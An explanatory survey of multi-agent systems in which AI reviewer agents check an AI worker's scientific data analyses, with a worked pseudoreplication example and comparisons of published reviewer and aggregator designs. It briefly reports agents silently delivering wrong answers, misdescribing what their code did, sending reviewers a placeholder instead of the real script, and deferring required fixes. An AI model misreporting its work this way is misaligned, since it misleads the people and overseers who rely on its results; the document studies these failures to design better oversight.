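# Multi-agent review of AI-generated scientific analyses: checking the code and the methodology separately

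## AI-run analyses and the two kinds of error they contain

In multi-agent review of AI-generated scientific analyses, one AI system analyses a dataset and other AI systems check its work before anyone relies on the result. The *worker agent* plans the analysis, writes and runs the code, and revises the plan and code after criticism. *Reviewer agents* run separately from the worker and report the problems they find. Some designs use a *code reviewer* to look for places where the program departs from the plan, and a *methodology reviewer* to look for reasons why the plan could not answer the question even if the program followed it exactly.

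### From a dataset to a report

These agents run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A model alone can write an analysis script but cannot run it. It becomes an agent when other software runs the code it writes, returns the output to it as text, and lets it choose the next step. This cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of time.

*Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) describes an illustrative run. A researcher supplies DNA sequencing files from a child and both parents and asks, in ordinary English, for variants that might matter clinically. The agent picks the software and starts aligning the sequences to a reference genome. When the alignment program rejects an index file in the wrong format, the agent rebuilds the index and continues. It filters the variants using the parents' DNA, looks up the rest in databases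 of known disease variants, and returns a ranked list, which a human then has to judge.

Real tasks can be much longer. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published biology studies, along with the research question and the methods to use. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and 695 model turns, which is a lot for a person to read, and cost $43. The best model reproduced 48% of the requested outputs closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. Failed analyses also often look finished. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 models on multi-step analyses and found that agents mostly made mistakes in carrying out the analysis, and much less often failed to deliver an answer.

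### Two kinds of error, both of them quiet

An *implementation error* is a mismatch between code and plan. In one OmicsBench failure, for example, the task specified a statistical filter and the agent applied its own instead. In a *methodological error*, the code follows the plan, but the plan cannot support the conclusion.

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 203 tasks, including one built to elicit a good example of a methodological error. The agent must find where in the genome a certain chemical mark occurs. The mark spreads over broad regions, but the standard software has a default setting meant for narrow peaks. With that setting, the software runs without an error message and returns a table that looks complete, but the broad regions are broken into fragments and the total marked area is too small. How to classify the error depends on how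 detailed the plan was. It is methodological if the plan named the narrow setting, but an implementation error if the plan called for a broad one and the code didn't use it.

Errors of either kind are *silent* when they raise no exception and leave a plausible result. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 580 runs on which the data-analysis agent DS-STAR had scored zero. In 405 of them, about 70%, the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a failure. Sometimes the agent's explanation is wrong too. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the agent writes that it excluded trial accounts, but its query includes them, so a reviewer who reads only the report would not notice the error.

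Agents are also worse at noticing errors that come without an error message. In the experiments of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error message from a tool as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. The second figure somewhat overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly.

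### Twelve people, 600 cells

An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of error. A laboratory measures the activity of one gene in 50 cells from each of 12 people, six patients and six healthy volunteers. The data table has 600 rows, one per cell. The diagnoses are in a separate table, and the worker agent joins the two tables on a person ID.

Two of the people visited the clinic twice, so their IDs appear twice in the diagnosis table. The join matches each of their cells to both entries and produces two rows per cell. These two people have 50 cells each, so this adds 2 × 50 = 100 rows, and the joined table has 700. The code doesn't crash, and every later step uses a table that includes their cells twice.

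The plan called for one row per cell, so this is an implementation error, and one line of code can catch it by comparing the row count before and after the join. A test like this, which ordinary code runs without a language model's judgment, is a *deterministic check*. Such checks still have to be chosen carefully. If two other people had been missing from the diagnosis table, a join that keeps only matching rows would have dropped 100 rows while duplicating 100, and the count would have stayed at 600. Checking that each ID occurs only once in the diagnosis table catches the duplication in both cases.

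Suppose the worker then repairs the join and runs the planned test, a t-test comparing 300 patient cells with 300 healthy ones. The t statistic is the difference between the group averages divided by its standard error, the expected size of chance variation in that difference. Here it is 4.0. With 600 independent measurements, chance alone would produce a value that far from zero less than once in ten thousand times.

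But the measurements are not independent. Cells from one person share genes and an environment, so they resemble each other more than they resemble another person's cells. The study is about people, so its sample size is 12. Statisticians call the mistake of counting such repeated measurements as separate subjects *pseudoreplication*.

The size of the mistake is easy to work out. Let σ² be the variance of a single measurement and ρ the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two cells from the same person. The sum of one person's m cells then has a variance made up of m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average:

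$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The t-test uses only σ²/m and leaves out the factor in brackets, which is called the *design effect*. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* describes it as the factor by which a study must grow when it randomises whole groups. With 50 cells per person and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so the t-test has understated it by a factor of about 3.3, and the corrected t is about 1.2 instead of 4.0. With 12 people, chance produces a value at least that far from zero roughly one time in four, so the laboratory does not have good evidence of an effect.

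An intraclass correlation of 0.2 is at the high end; *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.2. But the conclusion also holds at ρ = 0.05, where the corrected t is about 2.15, below the 2.23 that the usual 5% threshold requires with 12 people.

No test of the code will find this error, because the function computes a t-test correctly, the table has 600 rows, and a second programmer working from the same plan would also get 4.0. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes pseudoreplication as testing the wrong hypothesis, and gives the example of two rats measured ten times each. The p-value is 0.00000027 if the 20 measurements are treated as independent, but 0.287 if the sample size is taken to be two rats.

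In *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021) simulated realistic gene data with no true difference between groups and counted how often each method found one anyway, at a threshold that should allow 5%. With five people per group and 50 cells per person, methods that treated cells as independent found a false difference 34% to 64% of the time. For one widely used method, the rate rose from 56% to 86% as the number of cells per person increased from 50 to 500. Averaging each person's cells first lowered the rate to 2%.

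In those simulations, treating each person as a "batch" and subtracting the differences between batches before testing the cells raised the false alarm rate from 56% to 64%. The subtraction removes variation that the test needs to take into account. A methodology reviewer could therefore spot the dependence between cells, recommend this plausible correction, and make the analysis worse.

Human scientists often make this mistake, and Zimmerman and colleagues found it pervasive in the single-cell literature. *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* reanalyzed a published Alzheimer's study that had treated cells as independent. When the reanalysis combined the cells from each person, 96% of the genes that differed between groups were in microglia, the brain's immune cells, compared with 3% in the original study. Language models were presumably trained on many papers with this flaw,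 which is a reason not to rely on a reviewer agent to flag it.

### Why an analysis is harder to check than a program

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that the success of AI agents at programming does not carry over to empirical science. A coding agent can check its program against a specification and a set of tests, and every failure rules out a wrong program. An agent analysing a fixed dataset has no equivalent check. It can try other models, exclusions and adjustments, but without new measurements these mostly add to the number of defensible explanations.

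In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. Agent A was told to find that higher vitamin D goes with less depression, and Agent B was told to find no relationship. Both had to stick to defensible choices, and both found what they were told to find. Agent A reported a depression score 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), while Agent B reported essentially no change (p = 0.855).

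The demonstration is weaker than it looks. On a common scale, Agent A's estimate is −0.0045 points per unit, which lies inside Agent B's 95% confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. The two analyses differ more in their stated conclusions than in their numbers, and the main difference in B's method is that it is less precise. Still, a reader who saw only one report would come away with a firm and possibly wrong belief, even though neither program contained a bug that a test could find.

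Scientific methods can also be checked, so "software is checkable and science isn't" goes too far as a general claim. An analyst can simulate data in which the truth is known and see whether the method recovers it. Zimmerman and colleagues measured their false alarms this way. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* used a similar approach and found that cell-level methods reported hundreds of differing genes where none existed. The result of such a check depends on the simulation's assumptions. If the simulated cells had been independent, the t-test would have appeared sound.

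Another check is to compare an agent's output with a published result, as BixBench3 does. But Koch and colleagues had to prescribe the methods, because an agent might otherwise have lost marks for choosing a valid alternative. Their benchmark also inherits any mistakes the original scientists made.

Negative controls are analyses that should find nothing. In the 12-person example, the natural one is to shuffle the diagnoses among the people, keeping each person's cells together, and rerun the t-test. There are 924 ways to pick six "patients" out of 12. If the method were sound, about 5% of the shuffles would come out significant, but with a design effect of 10.8, more than half would. Ordinary code can run this check in seconds, so a deterministic check can expose a methodological error if someone thinks to ask for it. Programmers check row counts out of habit, but choosing to shuffle by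 person requires already knowing that people are the unit of study.

Sometimes the data do not contain the information needed to detect an error. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) examines experiments in which many cells descend from the same ancestor and so are not independent, just as cells from one person are not. In the common version of these experiments, the data do not record which cells share an ancestor, so a reviewer agent with full access to the code and the table could not see the problem. The study found it by using independent replicates and perturbations that should have had no effect.

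So the difference is one of degree, and results from RADAR, a system built by Yan and colleagues, give some evidence of its size. RADAR checks an agent's operations against recorded facts about the data. For instance, it rejects a merge of two five-row rankings with no key to pair them, which would have produced 25 rows. Among completed answers, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR. Errors of scope or selection, where the computation works but covers the wrong data, fell from 17.6% to 15.6%. These categories don't exactly match implementation and method, but the automatic checks reduced mechanical mistakes far more than mistaken choices.

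### Where the two reviewers came from

Code review and statistical review both predate language models. Programmers have formally inspected each other's code since at least the 1970s, when Michael Fagan described the practice at IBM, and medical journals began sending manuscripts to statistical referees around the same time. The two practices developed separately. Code reviewers usually take the program's purpose as given, while statistical referees usually see only the paper, not the code.

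*Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early attempt to automate the whole path from dataset to paper. The system works in 17 steps, which include exploring the data, forming a hypothesis and writing the paper. In the coding steps, rule-based guardrails inspect the script before it runs, catch errors while it runs, and check the output for common statistical mistakes. At some steps, a language model acting as reviewer then comments on the work, and the software passes the comments back to the model that did it.

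On two simple datasets, eight of ten papers had no major errors. On a more complicated one, a record of coronavirus infections in healthcare workers, the system wrongly merged the two data files or mishandled the time intervals, and neither the guardrails nor the reviewer caught the mistakes. About 15 short comments from a human were enough to produce a sound paper. When the task was to reproduce a published comparison of several prediction models, 90% of the papers were wrong, compared with 10% to 20% when the goal named fewer models. All of this ran on ChatGPT models of the 3.5 and 4 generations, so the error rates are out of date. The bad merge, though, is the same kind of error as the 12-person join.

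By August 2025, *K-Dense Analyst* (Li, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had used the term "dual validation" for pairing a code reviewer with a methodology reviewer. In the biology system it describes, a coding review agent and a science review agent both examine the same analysis.

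## Published designs: what the code reviewer and the methodology reviewer examine

K-Dense Analyst has ten agents in two nested loops. Agents in the outer *planning loop* decide what the analysis should do next. Agents in the inner *implementation loop* write the code for that step, run it and review the result. The code reviewer and the methodology reviewer are both in the inner loop.

### The two loops of K-Dense Analyst

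In the system Li and colleagues describe, an initial planning agent reads the request, judges how complicated it is and sets the criteria for success. A simple request, such as a database lookup, can go straight to the implementation loop. For a complicated one, an orchestrator agent manages a multi-step plan.

In the implementation loop, a coding planning agent breaks an objective into tasks, and a coding agent carries them out in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with bioinformatics software and example scripts. The coding review agent checks the technical quality of the implementation, and the science review agent checks whether the method is valid. A feedback summary agent combines their comments and decides whether the loop must run again. Once the loop stops, a planning review agent in the outer loop does its own review and either suggests next steps or declares the analysis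 complete. A report agent writes everything up.

Which part of the system can fix a methodological error depends on where the error enters this sequence. Suppose the laboratory with 12 people runs its study on K-Dense Analyst, and the outer plan only calls for comparing the gene's activity in patients and healthy volunteers. The implementation loop then chooses the t-test on 600 cells, and can drop it when the science review agent objects. But if the outer plan already specifies the t-test, the implementation loop is meant to carry it out. Correcting the method would mean overruling the plan or returning the problem to the outer loop, and Li and colleagues do not explain whether the science review agent can do either. The planning review agent is well placed to catch the error, but its job is to check the quality of the implementation and the coverage of the requirements, and a t-test on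 cells does cover the requirement to compare the groups.

The laboratory's question is also short enough that the initial planning agent might classify it as simple. The analysis would then skip the planning loop and, apparently, the planning review agent.

Only the coding agent can use shell commands and file operations. Li and colleagues say this is for security, because it keeps all computation in one enclosed place. The two reviewers therefore can't run programs or open files, and must judge from what the system gives them. If the coding review agent receives the row counts from before and after the join, it can see that 600 rows became 700. With only the script, it can only suspect a problem, because the join line is wrong only if an ID in the diagnosis table is repeated.

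### What Li and colleagues leave out

Li and colleagues do not specify what the two reviewers receive as input. They also do not report the prompts, the review criteria or any limit on the number of review rounds. Their text describes only nine of the ten agents. They come closest to listing criteria when they say that the system can notice inconsistent results, missing controls and more appropriate analytical approaches. Their three worked cases include plans, code and scores, but no objections from either reviewer.

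So an outsider cannot tell whether the science review agent was instructed to check what the unit of study is, the most important check in the 12-person example. The system scored 29.2% on the benchmark, against 18.3% for its underlying model alone, but that score reflects all ten agents and doesn't show how much the two reviewers contributed.

Li and colleagues planned to keep the software proprietary, but K-Dense later released a related open-source framework, *Agentic Data Scientist*. According to the announcement, a separate agent reviews the plan before any code runs, checking for gaps and whether the plan addresses the user's question. The official package page (K-Dense Inc., 2025) lists role prompts and the logic for review decisions among the source files, so anyone can read them. But the framework has one review agent for finished code, whereas K-Dense Analyst has two, so its prompts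 cannot supply the details missing from the earlier paper.

The single agent checks each stage against that stage's requirements to answer the question "Was this done correctly?" By that standard, a t-test on 600 cells is correct if the plan asked for one. Most of the responsibility for methodology moves to the plan reviewer and to a reflection agent, which revises the remaining plan when the data reveal something unexpected, such as a confounding variable. This helps the laboratory because pseudoreplication is visible in the plan before anyone has spent time on code. But a plan can be complete and answer the user's question without naming the statistical test. The worker would then choose the test later, and the only remaining reviewer would check whether the stage met its requirements, not whether the test was appropriate.

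The open-source reviewer has better access to files. It can read anything in the working folder, though it cannot run code. The laboratory's diagnosis table has 14 rows for 12 people, and a language model could spot the two repeated IDs by reading it. With thousands of people, reading would not reliably find them. The framework also summarises old events once more than 40 accumulate and truncates texts over 10 kilobytes, so a long printout may reach the reviewer incomplete.

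### Six reviewers for particle physics

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed scheme. The system, Just Furnish Context (JFC), starts from a short prompt, such as a request to measure a property of the Higgs boson, and analyses archived data from particle colliders. It works in phases, from strategy through data exploration, processing and statistical inference to the write-up. Each phase must produce a written document and pass review before the next one begins.

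All the agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, and each starts as a new process with no memory of earlier work, so the reviewers differ only in their instructions, tools and documents. Each role's instructions are in a separate text file, which readers can check through the framework link on the project's GitHub page, JFC-MIT.

Two of the six reviewers deal with presentation. A rendering reviewer compiles the final PDF and inspects its layout, and a bibliography validator checks that the citations refer to real publications. A constructive reviewer proposes improvements, such as additional cross-checks, and estimates the effort each would take. The other three, the critical reviewer, the physics reviewer and the plot validator, do most of the searching for errors.

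The *critical reviewer* has the longest brief, with eight mandatory steps:

1. Concentrate on the questions that matter in the current phase.
2. Classify each problem as A (blocking), B (important) or C (minor).
3. Compare the work, row by row, with the written conventions for this kind of analysis.
4. Compare it with published analyses and ask what a competing group would have that this one lacks.
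5. Go through a 14-point checklist for figures, covering such things as units on the axes and uncertainty bands.
6. Check that every plot makes physical sense, for instance that the distributions have plausible shapes and that the data agree with the simulation.
7. Compare the work with the documents from earlier phases to see whether anything has got worse.
8. Identify problems that began in an earlier phase.

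Each *finding*, meaning one reported problem, must point to a file or figure, explain the impact and suggest a fix.

Step 7 could catch the laboratory's bad join. If the document from the exploration phase records 600 cells and the next one records 700, a reviewer comparing them would see the discrepancy. Steps 3 and 4 are less help with the t-test, because they compare the work with common practice in its field. Zimmerman and colleagues found pseudoreplication throughout the single-cell literature, so a comparison with published analyses could easily convince the reviewer that running the test on individual cells is normal.

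The *physics reviewer* partly addresses this problem. Moreno and colleagues withhold the methodology specification, the conventions, the review checklists and all earlier review comments from it. It receives only the original prompt and the document under review, and must judge them as an outside referee would. They designed it this way because the worker and the critical reviewer rely on the same written standards. If the laboratory's conventions called for a t-test on all cells, the worker would run one and the critical reviewer would find full compliance. A reviewer that has never seen the conventions is more likely to question a sample size of 600 in a study of 12 people.

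Withholding the documents from the physics reviewer makes it more likely, but not certain, that the reviewer will catch mistakes in them. Without the documents, the reviewer has to rely on what the model learned in training, which the worker and the critical reviewer share, so withholding them does not protect against mistakes in the model. A reviewer who cannot see earlier comments also cannot tell whether the worker has dealt with them, and may reopen a question that others have settled for good reasons.

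### Checks that run as code

JFC's third agent that looks for errors, the *plot validator*, runs 35 programmatic checks on the figures and the numbers behind them, without viewing the images. Eight checks concern formatting, such as figure size and file type. Eleven test whether the physics is possible or plausible, and six test whether numbers agree between plots. The other ten look for red flags, such as negative event counts, fits that did not converge and predictions with zero uncertainty. Red flags automatically count as blocking problems, and the arbiter, the agent that combines the findings, may not downgrade them.

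One check concerns the *cutflow*, the number of events left after each selection. Selections only remove events, so the number must never rise. An equivalent rule for the laboratory would be that attaching diagnoses must not increase the number of cells. This rule would catch the jump from 600 to 700 but miss the version of the error in which the join also drops 100 rows.

Other checks are looser. One compares observed with simulated events in control regions, the parts of the data that physicists use to test their model of the background. The ratio of observed to simulated events should lie between 0.5 and 2.0, and it becomes a red flag only below 0.2 or above 5.0. These limits catch gross failures, but duplicating 100 of 600 rows inflates the count by a factor of 1.17, which is well within them.

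A check can also be wrong outside the field it came from. Particle collisions are independent of one another, so the uncertainty on a count of N events grows as √N, and the plot validator checks that it does. In the laboratory, if uncertainties had to match those of independent measurements, the flawed t-test would pass and the corrected analysis, whose standard error is about 3.3 times larger, would fail.

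JFC also assigns its reviewers unevenly. The strategy phase gets four, while the processing phase, in which the worker writes the code that selects and corrects the data, gets one plus the plot validator. None of the six role descriptions includes reading the analysis code line by line. JFC mostly looks for implementation errors through their effects on numbers, plots and documents. This works when an error changes something that a reviewer or a check covers.

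### Different models with the same brief

*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewing differently. Its system answers questions about climate by analysing climate model output and comparing it with observation-based records. The two reviewers run on different models, a Claude model and a GPT model in the published runs, and neither specialises in code or methodology. Both receive the task, the worker's rationale for its method, the complete code, the figures and some statistics from the run. For each problem they find, they must state how severe it is, which claim it affects, what kind of evidence supports the finding and how to fix it.

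The argument for this arrangement is that copies of one model share its biases. Pantiukhin and colleagues overstate this when they write that using the same model twice gives "zero epistemic independence". A language model's output is partly random, so two runs can find different problems, and JFC's reviewers also work from different documents. The evidence Pantiukhin and colleagues cite is also indirect. For example, a study by Liang and colleagues found that agents fail to correct themselves when they reconsider their own answers, but a fresh reviewer examines someone else's work. Still, the basic worry is sound, because asking a model twice won't help much if it consistently treats testing individual cells as acceptable.

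Using different models may not help either, if both learned the same belief from the same papers. Giving the reviewer a different role might then help more. A reviewer told to "name the unit of study and count how many there are" has to arrive at 12, whatever it learned about t-tests. A second model is the better remedy when the blind spot is specific to one company's model.

Division by role, unlike division by model, can leave an error outside both reviewers' responsibilities. In DISCERN's example of the broad chemical mark, the software used a default setting meant for narrow peaks. If neither the plan nor the script mentions the setting, a code reviewer comparing the two finds no mismatch, and a methodology reviewer who reads only the plan finds nothing wrong with it. In CMIP-Forge, each reviewer is responsible for everything, so neither can leave such an error to the other, but each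 has more to check.

Designers could combine the two schemes by assigning each role to two models, which would require four reviews per round. A simpler mixture, already used in the sample configuration of *Agentic Data Scientist*, assigns coding to a Claude model and reviewing to a Gemini model, so that the reviewer does not share a model with the worker. Moreno and colleagues and Pantiukhin and colleagues argue for their own arrangements, but neither group reports an experiment that compares dividing reviewers by role with dividing them by model.

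### Screening the code before it runs

CMIP-Forge does some of its checking before either reviewer is involved. In this deterministic check, called *static analysis*, a program converts each block of code into a tree of operations and searches the tree for known mistakes without running the code. Pantiukhin and colleagues added it because prompt instructions had not been enough to stop the worker from writing code that ran well but made no physical sense.

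Some rules block the code. One blocks scripts that fill a variable named after a climate model with random numbers, a sign that the worker failed to download the real data and invented some. Another rejects edge-detection filters borrowed from image processing, because they measure change per grid cell when a climate scientist needs change per kilometre. A third rule only warns about scripts that average over latitude and longitude without weighting. Grid cells shrink towards the poles, and one at 60° latitude covers half the area of one at the equator, so a plain average gives polar regions too much influence. The system also warns about scripts that shift all the data by a constant, which can be a way of forcing a result to match a baseline.

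The unweighted average is a methodological error if the plan calls for a plain mean, but ordinary code can find it. A rule of this kind can catch any mistake in method that leaves a recognisable pattern in the script. The laboratory could easily write one for its join. The join function in pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, has an optional setting that stops the program if the IDs in one table are not unique. A rule that rejected every join without this setting would turn a silent error into an error message, so no reviewer would have to spot the error.

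A rule for the t-test would be cruder. Static analysis has no access to the data, so it cannot determine whether 600 rows came from 600 people or from 12. It could flag every t-test in a script that mentions person IDs, but many of those warnings would be false alarms. A worker could also easily avoid triggering the rules by accident. The rule against invented data depends on the variable's name, so it would presumably miss random numbers stored under a neutral name.

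Pantiukhin and colleagues supplement the rules with tested functions for common operations, such as area-weighted averages, so that the worker doesn't have to write its own.

### Reading code and running it

Reviewers in CMIP-Forge also receive numbers that the worker did not choose. Whenever code runs, the system prints the minimum, mean, maximum and dimensions of the data and copies them into the reviewers' material. The reviewers are told to trust these numbers over assumptions based on a dataset's description.

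In the laboratory's case, the table's dimensions would reveal the faulty join, because the table would have 700 rows instead of 600. If the join had dropped as many rows as it duplicated, the dimensions would look right and the mean would shift by an amount that nobody could recognise as wrong. The pseudoreplication would show up only if the system printed the number of distinct people next to the number of rows.

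The worker supplies the rest of the reviewers' material. This is a weak point because a reviewer can only examine the code it receives. In one run, the worker sent a placeholder instead of its real script.

*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2025) describes ASCollab, a network of agents that search cancer datasets for new hypotheses and review each other's papers. The software extracts the code automatically, and a panel of reviewers with relevant expertise gets the report and the complete code without learning who wrote them. The reviewers can search the literature and the network's own archive, but they cannot run any code. They score each paper from 1 to 4 on support, soundness, significance and originality. Either an implementation error or a methodological error could lower the soundness score, so the author could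 not tell from the score alone which kind to look for.

The table compares what the reviewers in these systems have to work with. A dash marks something that the designers do not specify.

| Reviewer | Code | Outputs | Data | Plan or standards | Earlier reviews | Can run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Dense Analyst, both reviewers | – | – | No file access | – | – | No |
| *Agentic Data Scientist*, review agent | Can read files | Can read files | Can read files | Requirements of the stage | – | No |
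| JFC, critical reviewer | – | Document and figures | – | Methodology, conventions, earlier documents | – | – |
| JFC, physics reviewer | No | Document only | No | Original prompt only | Withheld | – |
| JFC, plot validator | Plotting code | Figures and their values | – | – | – | Yes, for its checks |
| CMIP-Forge, both reviewers | Complete | Figures and run statistics | Summary statistics only | Task and rationale | – | – |
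| ASCollab, reviewers | Complete | Report | – | As given in the report | – | No |

The details left unspecified, marked with dashes, matter as much as the entries. For example, Moreno and colleagues do not specify whether JFC's critical reviewer opens the analysis code or can rerun any of it, although its written procedure is the most thorough of all.

A reviewer can find some errors by reading the script and the report, but finding others requires running the code on the data. A reviewer in ASCollab could recognise the laboratory's pseudoreplication, because the script passes 300 values per group to a t-test and the report mentions 12 people. The same reviewer could not establish that the join went wrong, because the script would look identical whether or not two people had visited the clinic twice. The reviewer might ask for a row count, but would depend on the worker to supply it.

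Rerunning the t-test script would only give 4.0 again. To learn anything about the method, a reviewer has to write a new test, such as shuffling the diagnoses, and it is reading that leads them to suspect a problem worth testing. The ability to run code therefore matters more to a code reviewer than to a methodology reviewer, who can find the problem by reading and needs to run code mainly to show how large it is.

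### Systems without a pair of reviewers

Many systems do not divide the work in either of these ways. *BioMaster* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bioinformatics system in which a debug agent repairs crashes and a check agent compares each output with the plan for completeness and format. The system finished 47 of 49 tasks, meaning that the workflow ran successfully, but Su and colleagues did not assess whether the results were biologically valid.

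A small user study shows the kind of difference that such checks miss. Five people without bioinformatics training used BioMaster to find genes that differ between groups of cells. Their results included about 85% of the top genes an expert had selected. Most discrepancies came from choices such as filtering thresholds, and few came from failed runs. A file produced with a poor threshold is still complete and in the right format. The laboratory's 700-row table would also pass these checks, unless the plan specified how many rows to expect.

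A commercial product, Phylo's Biomni Lab, takes the opposite approach and reviews the science only once the work is finished. Its October 2026 documentation describes a single reviewer agent that looks for scientific errors, misuse of data, missing limitations and conclusions that the evidence does not support. By default the agent runs only when the user asks, so the laboratory's t-test would get no review unless someone there requested one. Phylo also offers an automatic mode but labels it experimental. It tells users to treat the result as a critique, not a certification, and to reproduce the key calculations independently for important work.

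## Published designs: how findings become a decision to revise, stop or ask a human

Reviewers produce lists of findings, which the system must turn into a single decision about what happens to the analysis. The *aggregator* is the agent or rule that makes this decision. In K-Dense Analyst, it is the feedback summary agent. A *review round* is one cycle of review, decision and revision.

Li and colleagues give no rule for what to do when the code reviewer approves the laboratory's script but the methodology reviewer rejects its t-test. The feedback summary agent might call for another round because of the one serious objection, or let the approval outweigh it. It might also soften the objection while merging the two reviews. If "the sample size is 12, not 600" becomes "consider the effect of repeated measurements", the worker can comply by adding a sentence to the report without changing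 the test.

Li and colleagues designed the system to need as little human intervention as possible, and the workflow they describe never requires human approval. They do recommend that scientific agents include a way for humans to override them, especially when the results inform important decisions.

### JFC's arbiter

Moreno and colleagues write out the rules for their aggregator, the arbiter. Its raw material is the severity that reviewers give each finding. An A is a problem that would cause a referee to reject the analysis, a B weakens the analysis, and a C concerns style or clarity. The arbiter reads all the reviews and the document under review, and then treats each finding according to one of five cases:

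1. If the reviewers agree, it accepts the finding at the higher severity.
2. If they disagree about the severity, it weighs their arguments, chooses a grade and records its reasons.
3. If only one reviewer raised the finding, it assesses independently whether the finding is valid.
4. If the reviewers contradict each other, it examines the document itself to settle the matter.
5. If the reviewers missed something, it adds a finding of its own.

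The first two cases overlap when two reviewers report the same problem and one calls it an A and the other a B. Under the first case the problem seems to become an A, which forces a revision, but under the second the arbiter chooses between A and B.

The third case probably applies most often, because JFC's reviewers work from different instructions and documents, so many findings will come from only one reviewer. The arbiter then has to rely on its own judgment, and it runs on the same Claude model as the reviewers and the worker. If that model tends to accept t-tests on individual cells, the physics reviewer might still object to one because of its unusual instructions, but the arbiter might then dismiss the objection. The arbiter does have to record every finding in a table, with the reviewer who raised it, the original grade, the final grade and the reason, so a person could later find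 the dismissed objection.

The arbiter ends each round with one of three verdicts. PASS means no A findings and no unresolved B findings remain. ITERATE means there are A findings that the worker can fix within the current phase. ESCALATE means a fundamental problem needs human judgment or a change to an earlier phase. ESCALATE gives JFC a route that Li and colleagues do not describe for K-Dense Analyst. If the laboratory's strategy document had prescribed the t-test on cells, a reviewer in a later phase could object and the arbiter could send the problem back to the phase that produced the document.

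The definitions leave it unclear what happens to an analysis whose last remaining problem is a B finding, since an unresolved B rules out PASS but only A findings trigger ITERATE. Moreno and colleagues provide a place for leftover B findings in the summary later given to a human, which suggests that the arbiter can count a B as resolved even if the worker has not removed the problem.

After an ITERATE verdict, the worker must show that it has addressed every A finding before the analysis can advance. Even so, Moreno and colleagues found that their agents often identified a problem correctly but put off fixing it, particularly when the fix required a sizeable analysis of its own. The framework has no way to compel that extra work.

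The arbiter must count every red flag from the plot validator's deterministic checks as an A. The advantage is that a negative event count can't pass review, however fluent the argument for it.

The disadvantage is that nobody inside the loop can overrule a check that is wrong. Suppose the laboratory had required a red flag whenever the table entering the statistical test did not have exactly 600 rows. That check would have caught the faulty join. But once the worker correctly averages each person's cells, the table has 12 rows and triggers the red flag. The arbiter cannot dismiss it, so either the worker goes back to 600 rows or a human changes the check. Checks that cannot be overruled are therefore safest for conditions that hold under any valid method, such as counts never being negative.

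### SciDER's critic and its approval step

Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SciDER*, describe a system that develops a research idea, analyses the data, runs experiments and writes a paper. They express its review loop in formal notation. In iteration *n*, a critic agent examines the current ideas, data report, code and results, and returns

$$\mathcal{F}^n = \Bigl(v^n,\ \bigl\{(d,\ \sigma_d^n,\ \delta_d^n)\bigr\}\Bigr)$$

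Here *v* is the verdict, either PASS or REVISE. The critic judges the work on several axes. For each axis *d*, it gives a confidence σ between 0 and 1 and a patch instruction δ, which tells the worker in plain language what to change. The instructions are meant to let the worker repair one part without rerunning unaffected stages. Lin and colleagues give no formula connecting the confidences to the verdict, so a reader cannot tell how low a confidence must be for the critic to return REVISE.

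The axes are accuracy, completeness and neutrality, which do not correspond to code and method. The laboratory's duplicated rows clearly fall under accuracy. Pseudoreplication fits less well, because the software computed the t statistic correctly, the report has no obvious gap, and nobody slanted the analysis. A capable critic could still report it under accuracy, but the name of the axis would not prompt the critic to count the people.

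The critic's verdict is only provisional. An approval step makes the final one:

$$v^n = \mathrm{Approve}\bigl(x^n,\ \mathcal{F}^n;\ \mathcal{D}_{ws}\bigr)$$

In this formula, *x* is the work under review and 𝒟_ws is the state of the workspace, the folder where the worker keeps its code, data and execution logs. When a human expert takes part, the expert sees the critic's feedback in a web interface and makes the decision. In unattended runs, a second agent checks the critic's claims against the workspace. Lin and colleagues added this step because a language model can give different answers when it judges the same work twice.

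Checking a criticism takes a lot of computation. The recorded runs that Lin and colleagues released as training data contain about 43,000 tokens (word fragments) per critic run and 79,000 per approval agent run. It is unknown whether the extra work improves the results, because their experiments test removing the idea search and the data analysis module, but not the critic or the approval step.

If the final verdict is REVISE, the feedback goes to the agents responsible for ideas, data and experiments. The critic also receives its own earlier feedback in the next round, whereas JFC's physics reviewer does not receive earlier reviews. The loop ends at the first PASS or when an agent has used up its retries (two by default).

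### A gate that opens when no blocker remains

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system in which the worker can reply to the reviewer's findings. The system performs *multiverse analysis*, which repeats a study under many defensible combinations of choices to see how often its conclusion holds. One agent lists the choices a researcher could have made with the data, and another decides which are valid. A third writes a script that runs the selected combinations, and a fourth reviews the script.

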